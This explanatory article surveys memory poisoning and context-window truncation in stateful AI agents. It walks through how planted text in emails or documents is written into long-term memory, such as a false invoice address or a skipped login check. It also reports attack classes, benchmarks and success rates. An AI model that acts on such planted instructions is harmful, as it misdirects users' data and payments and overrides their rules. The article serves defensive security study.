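# Cross-session contamination and context-window overflow in stateful AI agents

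## What does a stateful agent keep, and what happens when its context window fills?

A stateful AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and keeps information between steps and between sessions. Examples include a coding assistant that works through a repository for an afternoon and a personal assistant that still has, in October, the travel preferences its user mentioned in May. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, manages the history and stored notes. The harness also assembles the text that goes into each call and runs the model's tool calls.

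This bookkeeping creates two security problems. Cross-session contamination occurs when harmful or misplaced text from one session or user influences a later session or another user. Context overflow occurs when an agent's accumulated text exceeds what the model can take in, or a lower limit that the developer has set. The harness then has to refuse, delete or shorten some of the text, which may include an important instruction.

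### The working context and what outlives it

Models take in text as tokens, which are pieces of words. A rough estimator in Microsoft's *Compaction*, a guide to the company's Agent Framework, counts four characters as one token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives its size as one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the rest. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages or more.

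The context window has to hold the standing instructions, every message so far, every tool result, images and documents, the tool definitions, and the model's upcoming answer, including any reasoning before it. OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation* gives the example of a model with a 32,000-token window that reserves 4,096 tokens for its output, leaving about 28,000 for the conversation. Agents fill the window faster than chatbots do because they use tools. A single web page or log file can hold more text than a user types in a day, and since the harness sends the full history with every call, the tenth step includes the results of the first nine.

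The harness labels each message with a role. System messages, and in some products "developer" messages, hold the operator's standing instructions. User messages hold what the person typed, assistant messages hold the model's earlier replies, and tool results have their own label. The labels also set the priority of instructions. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main programming interface, states that system and developer instructions take precedence over the user's. When space runs out, many harnesses choose what to delete by label and age.

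A session is one bounded run of the agent, and it starts with a fresh context. Information from one session can therefore influence another only if the first leaves a side effect that outlasts it, as Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* This side effect is usually an entry in long-term memory, which is text that the harness stores outside the context window and loads into later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort the contents of long-term memory by kind. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory holds records of past actions and their results. Procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps, and Dash and colleagues rate it the higher-impact target because the agent loads and follows those steps when a task seems to match.

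Xie and colleagues define an agent's state more broadly, to include workspace files, databases and any state that connected applications maintain. Under that definition, an agent with its memory feature switched off can still be stateful, because a note in a project folder also carries over to the next session.

Stored text affects nothing until the harness or the agent puts it in the model's context. Xie and colleagues distinguish unconditional loading, where stored text enters the context by default, from conditional loading, where it enters only if a search retrieves it, the agent opens the file, or a tool returns it. An instruction file that loads at the start of every session is an example of unconditional loading. Fetching a handful of facts per request from a database of several thousand is conditional loading, and an attacker who plants text in that database also needs the right search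 to retrieve it.

### One turn of the memory cycle

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, give the cycle a compact notation. Sessions run in order, $t = 1, \dots, T$, with one task in each. In session $t$ the user sends a request $x_t$. The agent takes a number of actions, $K_t$ of them; each action $a_{t,k}$ is a tool call, and each brings back an observation $o_{t,k}$. The session ends with a response $r_t$. The complete record is the trajectory

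$$\tau_t = (x_t, a_{t,1}, o_{t,1}, \dots, a_{t,K_t}, o_{t,K_t}, r_t).$$

$M_t$ is the state of the memory once session $t$ is over, and $M_0$ is empty. The cycle begins with retrieval:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Here $\rho$ (rho) is the retrieval mechanism. It takes the memory as the previous session left it, together with the new request, and returns the context $c_t$, for instance the few entries whose meaning lies closest to the request. The harness joins $c_t$ to $x_t$ before the model starts to reason. The agent then works through its actions and observations, and after the response comes the write:

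$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

The update, $U$, may extract facts from the record, link them to older notes, merge duplicates or rewrite existing entries, depending on the product. Yang and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about its form.

In the second formula, $U$ receives all of $\tau_t$, which contains the user's request and every observation, including web pages and emails written by people the user has never met. The formula doesn't separate the request from the observations.

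Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an email about invoices. Suppose (the session numbers are only illustrative) that in session 3 the agent reads a false claim in an email that the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. The email is an observation, so it becomes part of $\tau_3$, and $U$ may store the claim in $M_3$ as the user's preference. In session 9 the user asks the agent to send an invoice. Because the request resembles the stored entry, $\rho$ returns that entry in $c_9$, and the agent also sends the invoice to that address, even though the email left the context six sessions earlier. The agent leaks every invoice it sends after reading the email, whereas an agent without memory might have leaked only one, on the day it read the email.

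In Yang and colleagues' notation, an agent reads memory once before the session and writes to it once afterward. Many agents in real products also write during a task, because the user tells them to remember something or because they have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. Dash and colleagues note that some agents also write to long-term memory when the context window fills up, which links overflow to cross-session contamination.

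### What a harness can do at the limit

The formulas take $\tau_t$ as complete, but a long session can outgrow the window well before it ends. Harnesses then have a handful of options, and many products let the developer combine them. (The vocabulary is loose. Microsoft uses "compaction" for every method of shrinking a history, plain deletion included. In the narrower sense, truncation drops part of the history and compaction replaces part of it with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes.)

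One policy is to refuse oversized input, which is the default in OpenAI's main interface. According to OpenAI's documentation, a request that exceeds the window fails with an error when truncation is set to "disabled". Anthropic also returns an error ("prompt is too long") when the input alone exceeds the window. If the input fits but the answer might not, Anthropic's newer models accept the request and stop if they reach the limit, returning a code that gives the reason. Refusal doesn't silently drop anything, but it stalls the agent, so long-running agents nearly always add another policy.

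Some systems **drop the oldest turns**. When a developer sets the same OpenAI option to "auto", the service removes items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits. TanStack's *Compaction*, documentation for a web-development toolkit, lists this policy as the default and describes a short marker that replaces the deleted messages. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, leaves no marker. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a third-party course, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error, so the user sees an ordinary answer. It keeps system messages where it can and records the event only in a debugging log that most users never switch on.

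Some harnesses keep the first and last turns and cut from the middle, because the opening of a conversation often states the task. RactoGateway, a small open-source library, by default always keeps the first two messages and a set number of the latest. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, from an earlier version of one of its libraries, describes the "auto" setting as dropping items "in the middle of the conversation". OpenAI has since changed the description of "auto" so that the earliest items are dropped first. A developer who relied on the old description to protect a user's opening instructions would lose those instructions first under the new one.

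A harness can **clear old tool results**, which take up much of the window, and leave the conversation intact. Anthropic offers this as an option for agents. Microsoft collapses each older tool call and its results into a line that names the tools or, in the Python version, briefly gives the result, such as a weather report. It leaves user messages and the model's plain replies unchanged, and recommends this method as a first pass before more aggressive ones.

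**A model can summarise the conversation.** Anthropic calls server-side compaction the primary strategy for long conversations and agent work, though the feature is still in beta. Its consumer app automatically summarises earlier messages as the limit approaches for paying users with code execution enabled, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude error messages*. OpenAI lets developers set a token threshold. Once the conversation crosses it, the server compacts the history partway through the response, prunes the context and continues. This produces an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for human reading, so a developer cannot read it to check whether a particular rule survived. The compacted window may also hold some earlier items in their original form.

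The model that summarises an agent's history has a context window too, so its input can also overflow. LangChain's *SummarizationMiddleware*, a component of a widely used agent library, by default trims the messages to a token cap before requesting a summary. If the request is still too long, it cuts out the middle of the history and tries once more. Instructions in the removed text never reach the summariser. Microsoft suggests using a smaller, cheaper model to summarise. Its default prompt lists key facts, decisions, user preferences and tool outcomes as things to include, but not who stated each preference.

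What each product protects by default varies more than one might expect:

| Product and policy | What it removes or replaces | What it protects by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, truncation on "auto" | Items from the start of the conversation | The description names no exempt messages |
| Microsoft, truncation (C#) | Oldest message groups | System messages and the latest 32 groups |
| Microsoft, sliding window (C#) | Oldest user turns, with the replies to them | System messages and the latest group |
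| Microsoft, tool-result collapsing (C#) | Older tool calls and their results | System, user and plain assistant messages; the latest 2 groups |
| Microsoft, summarisation (C#) | Older conversation | System messages and the latest 4 groups |
| LangChain, summarisation | Older messages, once the developer sets a trigger | The latest 20 messages |

A "group" in Microsoft's scheme is a set of messages that must be kept or removed together, such as a tool call and its result, because a model's interface rejects one without the other. Microsoft marks the framework as experimental, so the numbers may change.

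Agent designs often protect the operator's system messages and the most recent activity. Once a session has run for a while, a rule that the user typed in the opening message falls into neither category. If the operator of an email agent puts "never write to anyone outside the company" into the system message, all of Microsoft's policies preserve it. If the user types the same sentence at nine in the morning, by the afternoon it may be the oldest message the harness can delete. Some designs guard against this. *Compaction*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes summary compaction in Inspect, the institute's testing framework, which preserves the input messages as well as the system messages and replaces only the history after them.

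Developers can also chain these methods, from gentle to drastic. Microsoft's example first collapses old tool results, then summarises older conversation, then keeps only the last four user turns, and finally drops the oldest groups of messages if the total is still too high. Over a long day, one instruction could go through several of these steps.

Text removed from the context may remain elsewhere in the system. LangChain explains that the Deep Agents version of its summariser appends the messages it evicts to a history file. Microsoft warns that summaries can also become part of the stored history if a developer attaches its compaction component in one particular way. A summary that a model wrote to save space for the next call would then remain after that call, along with any mistakes it contains.

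### The attacker

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. The indirect version works because, as Dash and colleagues explain, a language model processes its whole input as a single sequence of tokens, with no structural line between instructions and data. The role labels are part of that sequence. Training can teach a model to give these labels weight, but the model can still act on a sentence in a tool result as though its user had written it. In a stateless system, the effect lasts as long as the hostile text stays in the context. An agent with memory may keep the text beyond that point. Causing an agent to store attacker-chosen text in long-term memory is called memory poisoning.

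Most of the evidence concerns an attacker who controls some of the material the agent reads but has no access to the model, the harness's code, the memory store or the user's messages. Yang and colleagues allow the attacker only one addition to one tool result, after which ordinary tasks continue without interference. Dash and colleagues also assume the attacker does not know which model is running or what its memory already contains, and can use only trial and error and the public documentation. Xie and colleagues include user input among the attacker's routes, so their success rates cover some situations that someone who can only send an email could not bring about.

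An attacker can plant harmful text in one session that enters the agent's memory and steers later sessions. An agent can also lose text it needs, as when truncation or compaction removes the user's rules and the agent carries on without them.

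## How does malicious text get from one session into later ones?

A planted instruction reaches a later session in four stages, which Xie and colleagues name injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. They call this process cross-session stored prompt injection. Yang and colleagues' example, an invoice email that falsely claims the user wants invoices copied to a certain address, goes through all four stages.

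Injection happens when the agent reads the email, which the harness adds to the context as a tool result. This can happen while the user is away. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how personal agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, also run in the background. A scheduler starts the agent at set times, for instance to look for urgent mail, using a system-generated prompt in place of a user's message. The user gets a notification only if a preset condition holds.

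The attack becomes persistent when the agent, or a memory component that runs after it, writes a note that the user wants invoices copied to that address. The note is shorter than the email and probably doesn't mention it. Xie and colleagues' definition covers such notes because the stored version can be a paraphrase or a summary, as long as it derives from the attacker's text. The note remains after the session ends, the harness discards the context, and the user deletes the email.

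Three weeks later the user asks the agent to invoice a client. The harness or the agent brings the note into the new context (incorporation), and the model adds the extra address to the outgoing message (activation). The attacker has done nothing since sending the email, and didn't need to know when the user would next send an invoice or how the user would word the request.

Xie and colleagues compare this with stored cross-site scripting, an old attack on websites. In that attack, someone saves hostile code in a site's database, perhaps through a comment form. The site later serves the code to other visitors, whose browsers run it.

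### Why storage alone gives no influence

In a simplified form of Xie and colleagues' notation, $P$ is everything the system holds at a given step that can outlast the session. The system reads some part of it,

$$p = \text{Access}(P),$$

and assembles the context the model will see:

$$C = A(q, p, H, I).$$

Here $q$ is the current input, $H$ is the history of the current session, $I$ is the operator's and developer's instructions, and $A$ is the procedure that joins them. The model receives only $C$, so stored text outside $p$ has no effect at that step.

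The attacker can influence $P$ but cannot force anything into $p$. The attack's overall success rate is therefore the product of three rates: how often an attempt produces a write, how often a later session loads what the agent wrote, and how often the loaded text changes what the agent does.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, malicious text in stores that load by default entered the later session every time. Text that the agent had to retrieve entered about half the time. When it didn't, it was usually because the agent never ran a search.

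A search can also miss malicious text that is stored in memory. Graphiti, one of the five open-source memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested, keeps a record of each session and also extracts short facts about how people and things relate. Its search returns the facts. In a banking run they inspected, the session record contained the planted text word for word, but the search result left it out. Memora, another of the five, can do the reverse, because it can follow a link from a fact to the session it came from. In one run, the search did not return the poisoned session, but a harmless fact in the results was linked to it, so Memora added the session to the context.

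Once loaded, the text still has to outweigh whatever else the model is considering. Xie and colleagues separate attacks that plant a false fact, attacks that bias a choice, and attacks that change a tool call. False facts succeeded most often and biased choices least. Their explanation is that a model can accept a false fact as background, while a biased choice has to override the criteria the user has already given. (The invoice note reads like a preference, but in this scheme it attacks an action, because it changes where the agent sends a message. An attack on preferences would tilt the agent's choice between, say, two hotels.)

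### Four write channels and nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues identify four write channels through which the note can be created. The channels differ in what starts the write and in what determines its content.

In an explicit instruction-executed write, the agent follows an instruction in its context to save something and saves it as worded. The invoice email would use this channel if its author added an instruction to record the new address. In a system prompt-driven write, the agent follows the operator's standing instructions to keep relevant information, so the email only has to mention the address in passing and the agent will save it if the model classifies it as relevant.

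A compaction-driven write happens when the context fills up or the session ends. The agent condenses a long day of correspondence into notes, which include the false address. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill. If it copied an invoice to the false address during that task, its skill for sending invoices will include that step.

When writes failed in Xie and colleagues' experiments, it was usually because the model explicitly refused. Dash and colleagues describe the explicit channel as one where the agent stores what it is told without further reasoning, which is therefore too strong as a general claim.

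Dash and colleagues identify nine weaknesses that make the channels exploitable: two in the model, two in the wording of prompts and five in the surrounding system.

| Weakness | Plain example | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model: no firm line between instructions and data | A web page contains a request to save a setting, and the agent saves it | Explicit instruction |
| Model: weak attribution of sources | The agent reads an email alongside the user's message and credits the email's rule to the user | System prompt, compaction |
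| Prompt: vague saving policy | The operator asks for "important" information, and a false bank detail looks important | System prompt |
| Prompt: compaction that ignores sources | A summary lists a vendor's demand among the user's decisions | Compaction |
| System: no check before storage | The agent writes a note to skip a login check, and the store accepts it | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
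| System: one context for all sources | A stranger's attachment sits beside the user's request while the agent chooses what to keep | Explicit instruction, system prompt, compaction |
| System: compaction that outsiders can trigger | A sender attaches a document long enough to fill the window while the planted line is still in it | Compaction |
| System: no check on new skills | A new skill includes a download from a stranger's server, and nobody reviews it | Experience to procedure |
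| System: self-improvement that entrenches errors | Each run without an error counts as proof that the skill works, so revisions keep the download | Experience to procedure |

Some of these nine faults are related. Dash and colleagues treat the missing check on skills as the counterpart of the missing check on ordinary notes, and weak attribution would matter much less if the sources didn't share a context. The two skill weaknesses apply only to Hermes, Nous Research's agent, because OpenClaw, the other agent they tested, doesn't write skills from experience.

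### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues sort attacks by which of these weaknesses they use. In the simplest class, explicit command insertion, a web page tells the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication (the second check at login), and later sessions skip it. Conditional command insertion takes effect only when the user says something ordinary. For example, a document tells the agent to record a 90-day exemption from the login check if the user answers "yes". The agent summarises the document and ends with a question, the user says yes, and the agent records the exemption. This attack is hard to investigate afterwards because the user really did say yes.

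In salience-driven compaction poisoning, an attacker writes a document that repeats a claim in several wordings, for instance that returning customers don't need the second login check. The model that compacts the session treats the repetition as a sign that the claim is important.

The remaining classes contain no command. In policy-conformant fact injection, a guide to an office network lists a fake site as the normal place to re-enter a Wi-Fi password, and the agent saves this as network policy. In false precedent insertion, a file contains an invented log of a past job, formatted like the agent's own records, in which a configuration file came from the attacker's server. The agent stores the log as experience and fetches the configuration file from that server next time. Skill-procedure insertion uses similar material against an agent that writes skills, so the bad step ends up in a procedure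 the agent loads for every matching task.

Dash and colleagues call an attack "strong-signal" if its text contains a pattern that a filter could find in the raw input, and "weak-signal" if it reads like legitimate content. They classify repetition as strong-signal, but their example is a handful of ordinary-looking statements about login rules with no command in them, so a filter that examined each sentence separately would find little.

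*MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark for attacks on memory, sorts poisoned records by when the harm appears. Some records are harmful on their own, some become harmful only when a search returns several of them together, and others lie dormant until a natural event in the conversation triggers them. An attacker could split the invoice attack across three notes, one naming a firm as the user's accountants, one giving the firm's address, and one stating that the accountants receive copies of invoices. A reviewer who saw only one of these notes would have no reason to delete it.

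### Why a model saves text it merely read

The harness labels an email as a tool result, so a model that respected the label would not treat a sentence in the email as the user's wish. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) presents some direct evidence that models make this mistake because they infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

To measure this, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's label and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only how the label changed that activity. They then applied it to text that sounded like a user but was labeled as a tool result. If the model identified roles by their labels alone, the classifier should have put the probability of "user" near zero. In three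 of the models, that probability was between 79 and 88 percent.

An email that sounds like the user's own request can therefore gain some of the user's authority. Ye and colleagues studied hijacking within a session and did not test memory writes, but their result probably applies to memory too, since saving a note is often just another tool call.

Role confusion explains commands well, but it explains the fake Wi-Fi policy much less well, because that text doesn't sound like a user and doesn't ask for anything. The model's standing rule for what to save explains that case better. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an "auto memory" feature in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model saves build commands, debugging insights, preferences and similar information if they would be useful in a future conversation. The stated test doesn't mention who supplied the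 information. A false invoice address easily passes because it would be very useful if it were true, so a model that saved it would be following its instructions.

In some systems the agent doesn't choose what to store, so the contents of a malicious email can enter memory even if the agent ignores the email. Yang and colleagues give the memory system the record of each finished session, and the memory system often uses its own model to extract what to keep. Four of their five systems stored some version of the planted text in nearly every run, although the agent followed the attacker's instruction in only about a quarter of the sessions where it first read that instruction.

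The user could catch the mistake at this point, but Zhang and colleagues observe that personal agents usually hide tool calls from the chat and that people seldom open the files or databases where memory is stored. The user does see the agent's reply, and can object if the agent says it has noted a new address for invoices. Zhang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the reply doesn't reveal it.

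### Who can write to each store, and when it loads

Published attacks differ in who writes the malicious text to the agent's memory store. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks through social media posts, surveys them on this point. In some, such as AgentPoison, the attacker inserts records directly, which assumes write access to the store. In others, the agent writes the record from content it has read, or agents pass the attacker's idea to each other and each one stores it. MINJA requires only that the attacker can send the agent queries. How much access an attacker needs depends mostly on the kind of store.

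| Store | Who can write to it | When it loads |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted user facts | The user; the agent or an extraction model, from anything in the session | At every start in Hermes; after a search in OpenClaw and Mem0 |
| Session summaries and records | The model or program that processes the finished session | After a search in A-MEM; in Letta, core notes always and older records after a search |
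| Retrieved past examples | The agent, from its own tasks and from logs it has read | When a new task resembles an old one |
| Instruction files | Anyone who can edit the file, in some products including the agent | Usually at every start; some when the agent opens a matching file |
| Shared team memory | The agent, while working for a member with write access | When a fact seems relevant to any member's task |

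(Mem0, A-MEM and Letta are the other three memory systems in Yang and colleagues' comparison.)

Hermes and OpenClaw bring extracted facts into later sessions differently. According to Dash and colleagues, Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt as a fixed snapshot when a session starts, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. With the snapshot, an attacker doesn't need the agent to run a search. The snapshot also moves text that entered in a tool result, the least trusted kind of text, into the operator's own instructions, even though the text is no more trustworthy than before.

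Summaries and session records combine information from different sources by design. A-MEM saves each finished session as a note, links it to related notes, and may rewrite older ones as new material arrives. Letta runs a background process that can move information into a small block of core notes, which it includes with every request. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the injected instruction entered such a block in the first session and was still at the top of the agent's memory input before the twentieth session.

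Malicious text planted as a past example must match the later task more closely, because the agent retrieves past examples by similarity. A matching example gives the agent a whole procedure with a successful ending to copy, which is more persuasive than a bare statement.

Instruction files load most reliably, and users of coding agents may not think of them as memory. In Claude Code, users write instructions in files named CLAUDE.md. Those in the working folder and the folders above it load in full at launch, and those in subfolders load when the agent reads something there. A project's file is shared with the code through version control, so anyone whose change the team accepts can alter what every teammate's agent reads at startup. The file can also import other files, up to four steps deep. Anthropic's example imports the project's README, so a line that someone adds to that README would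 load into every session too. Claude Code shows an approval dialog the first time it meets external imports in a project.

Alongside these files, Claude Code loads notes that the agent writes itself. This auto memory is on by default, and its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes are loaded into each session. OpenClaw mixes instructions and notes further. Its workspace holds instructions, a persona, a user profile and memories as plain text files, and Zhang and colleagues note that such an agent may edit its persistent state by itself. The contents of an email could then, in principle, become a standing instruction.

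When a team shares memory, what an agent stores in one person's session can reach other people's sessions. According to *About GitHub Copilot Memory*, GitHub's coding assistant stores facts about a code repository and offers them to every user who has the memory feature in that repository. Personal preferences go only to the user they came from. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) gives the example of a review agent that reads a proposed change, sees three files updated to the same version number, and stores the fact that the version numbers have to match, with citations to the code.

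GitHub limits this store in several ways. Copilot creates such facts only in response to actions by users with write access to the repository. It checks a fact's citations against the current code before using the fact, and it deletes entries that go unused for 28 days. GitHub (2026) announced in May that when Copilot asks permission to save an entry, the prompt now shows whether the entry will be private or visible to all contributors.

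The rule about write access appears to restrict whose actions can create a fact, but not whose text Copilot reads while creating it. A maintainer who requests a review of an outsider's change would satisfy the rule, and GitHub confirms that facts can come from changes the team later rejected. The citation check is then the main protection. It should stop a claim that the current code doesn't support, but it may be less effective against a claim that is accurate about the code and harmful as advice.

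### How planted text renews itself

The note about invoices starts as a single memory entry, but the agent can create another by acting on it. When the agent sends an invoice to both the client and the false address, the record of that session, including the extra recipient, goes to the memory system. The system may then store a new entry that lists both addresses for this client's invoices. This entry comes from something the agent did on the user's behalf, and it no longer has any visible link to the email.

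Yang and colleagues call these two effects persistence and propagation. (Their persistence is narrower than Xie and colleagues' stage of the same name.) Persistence means that a later session retrieves a poisoned entry from the session where the agent first read the text. Propagation means that it retrieves a poisoned entry that a later session created, or a formerly harmless entry that a later session rewrote. For each later session, let $o = 1$ if the retrieved text includes an original poisoned entry and $d = 1$ if it includes a descendant, with 0 otherwise. If $N_R$ is the number of sessions that retrieved any poison, the shares are

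$$\text{PE} = \frac{\sum o(1-d)}{N_R}, \quad \text{PR} = \frac{\sum (1-o)d}{N_R}, \quad \text{PP} = \frac{\sum od}{N_R}.$$

PE is the share with originals only, PR the share with descendants only, and PP the share with both. In the table's runs, the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and stayed within one kind of work, such as banking or travel. For the runs in the last column, Yang and colleagues first tuned the planted text to the particular memory system.

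| Memory system | Originals only | Descendants only | Both | Any descendant, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 37% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 52% |

With ordinary text, 18 to 40 percent of the sessions that retrieved poisoned text retrieved at least one descendant of the original entry. After tuning, 37 to 63 percent did. Deleting only the original entry just before those sessions would have left poisoned text in the agent's context.

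The figures could well be higher in some products. Yang and colleagues leave retrieved memories out of the session record they store, so that old entries don't get copied into new ones. Descendants in their runs can therefore only come from what the agent did, said or read during the session. A harness that saved its entire context, including retrieved memories, would copy the planted text whether or not the agent acted on it.

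Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement, so the agent is more likely to follow it. This is plausible, but their data aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The tuned text led to more descendants and more harmful actions. Since each harmful action can create a descendant, the harmful actions may mostly be causing the extra descendants rather than resulting from them.

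Skills are a clearer case of renewal, because an agent such as Hermes revises a skill after using it. If a download from the attacker's server completes without an error, the agent treats the step as sound. Later steps may then depend on the downloaded file, so removing the bad step would break the skill. An attack called Zombie Agents deliberately exploits this kind of self-reinforcement. Where several agents exchange messages or share a store, contamination can also spread beyond the user who received the email. A colleague's agent can retrieve the record of a tainted task, repeat the task, and store its own record.

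## How often does planted memory change what an agent does later?

Studies of planted memory often report a single success rate, which may describe the write, the later retrieval or the agent's action. Let $w$ be the chance that the planted text enters memory, $r$ the chance that a later session retrieves it once stored, and $a$ the chance that the agent acts on it once it is in the context.

Take an invented case with $w = 0.9$, $r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.7$. The expected share of later sessions that the attack affects is

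$$w\,r\,a = 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.315.$$

An attacker who wants a single misdirected payment cares more about the chance of at least one affected session. Once memory holds the text, each session escapes with probability $1 - ra = 0.65$, so over ten sessions the chance of at least one hit is

$$w\left(1-(1-ra)^{10}\right) = 0.9 \times (1 - 0.65^{10}) \approx 0.89.$$

An attack that fails in two of every three sessions therefore still has almost a 90% chance of working at least once. The factor $w$ is outside the bracket because the memory is written only once, so the probability can't exceed 0.9 however many sessions follow.

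The second formula assumes that sessions after the write are independent and share the same $r$ and $a$, which isn't true of real sessions. Suppose half of all users send invoices in every session and always retrieve a planted note about invoices, while the other half never do. The expected share is still 0.315, but the chance of at least one harmful action in a given user's ten sessions drops to about 0.45, because half the users are never exposed. Self-renewing entries raise that chance, since each harmful action can make the next retrieval more likely.

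### What existing memories do to the attack

In MINJA, an attack from 2025, an ordinary user of a shared agent plants false memories in it just by sending queries. The agent stores past exchanges as worked examples and shows the model the most similar ones when a new query arrives. In a hospital, the attacker might ask about one patient and add a plausible note that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent follows the note and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the query with a shorter note each time, until the stored example is brief and looks harmless. A clinician who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data.

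MINJA reportedly achieved injection success above 95 percent and, on most datasets, attack success above 70 percent. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* but object that the original tests mostly used agents with very little in memory. They reran the attack on an electronic health records agent whose memory all staff share. They used one pair of patient numbers, one clean question (how long the patient's last intensive care stay was) and 50 variants of the misleading note. Each attack used two poisoned queries, and the agent retrieved at most three past exchanges.

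Before the attack, the memory was empty in the baseline, while in the comparison it held six legitimate exchanges, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Memory before the attack | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Empty | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Legitimate entries | 26.67% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Empty | 100% | 52.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Legitimate entries | 99.95% | 0% |

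The two models resisted the attack at different steps. With GPT-4o-mini, legitimate entries displaced the malicious ones from the three retrieval slots. The agent ranks past queries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A clean question about the patient is closer in spelling to earlier clean questions than to the attacker's, which also contain a second patient number. With Llama, injection success hardly changed, but the model never used the wrong number. Sunil and colleagues think it copied the pattern of the correct examples beside the malicious ones. Sending four poisoned queries instead of two made no significant difference for either model.

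The drop is large, but the evidence for it is limited. One question about one patient can't represent a hospital's workload, and both models are small and old. The percentages for GPT-4o-mini with legitimate entries don't correspond to whole numbers out of 50, so the number of trials behind them is uncertain. An attacker who knew that the agent ranks by spelling could also word the queries to suit that ranking. Still, the experiment exposes a weakness in any figure from an agent that starts with an empty memory, because the search can return only the attacker's entries.

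### How often the text gets written

An attacker who can't send queries has to rely on a document that the user opens. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. In this attack, such a document causes an assistant to store a false statement about its user. They built 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, using documents from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and in the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent does with its tools.

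The attack wraps each false memory in a reusable template. The template came from a search in which one model proposed versions, another criticised the failures, and the versions that worked best on assistants outside the search were kept. An older technique, which places the false memory in a fake user review at the end of the document, got GPT-5.5 to write conversational memories in 4.2 percent of cases. The optimised template did so in 99.8 percent.

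The table gives writing rates for assistants that manage memory through their own tools. The last two columns give the share of later sessions in which a poisoned memory, once in the context, changed the assistant's behavior on a related task.

| Model | Written, conversational goals | Written, agent-action goals | Acted on, conversation | Acted on, agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
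| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved memories meant to influence an agent's actions, and it often explicitly refused to. But once such a memory was in its context, the model acted on it in 60 percent of related tasks. A model's reluctance to save these memories is therefore a poor guide to whether it will act on them later.

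How often planted content gets written to memory also depends on the harness. When a separate memory manager watched the conversation and decided what to keep, the rate for agent-action goals fell to 46.5 percent with GPT-5.5 and stayed at 82.5 percent with DeepSeek. GPT-5.5's near-perfect rate also dropped when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in setups modelled on how Claude's and Gemini's present documents and memory tools.

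They then took a subset of attacks that had already succeeded and tried them by hand in the vendors' public web interfaces. The false memory appeared in 24 of 25 cases with ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude and 22 of 25 with Kimi. Because these attacks had worked before, the counts confirm that the method works in deployed assistants but don't estimate how often an arbitrary attempt would succeed.

Dash and colleagues also found that results depended on the harness when the model stayed the same. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases in seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running code. Its "attack success rate" measures only whether the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is written to memory, which a judge model checks after the session. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in both agents, the average rate was 34.25 percent on OpenClaw and 66.67 percent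 on Hermes. The headline figure of 50.46 percent is the mean of the two.

Hermes has a more permissive saving policy than OpenClaw, and it starts compacting its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's document easily reaches. The gap between the agents was widest for false facts that contain no command, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33 percent of cases and Hermes in 64.50 percent.

### Whether the later task has to match

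After the false memories were stored, Pulipaka and colleagues mixed them with harmless ones and began new sessions without the hostile document. Half of the new tasks were related to the false memory. A model that picked relevant memories for each request retrieved the false one in 90 to 98 percent of related tasks, but only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones.

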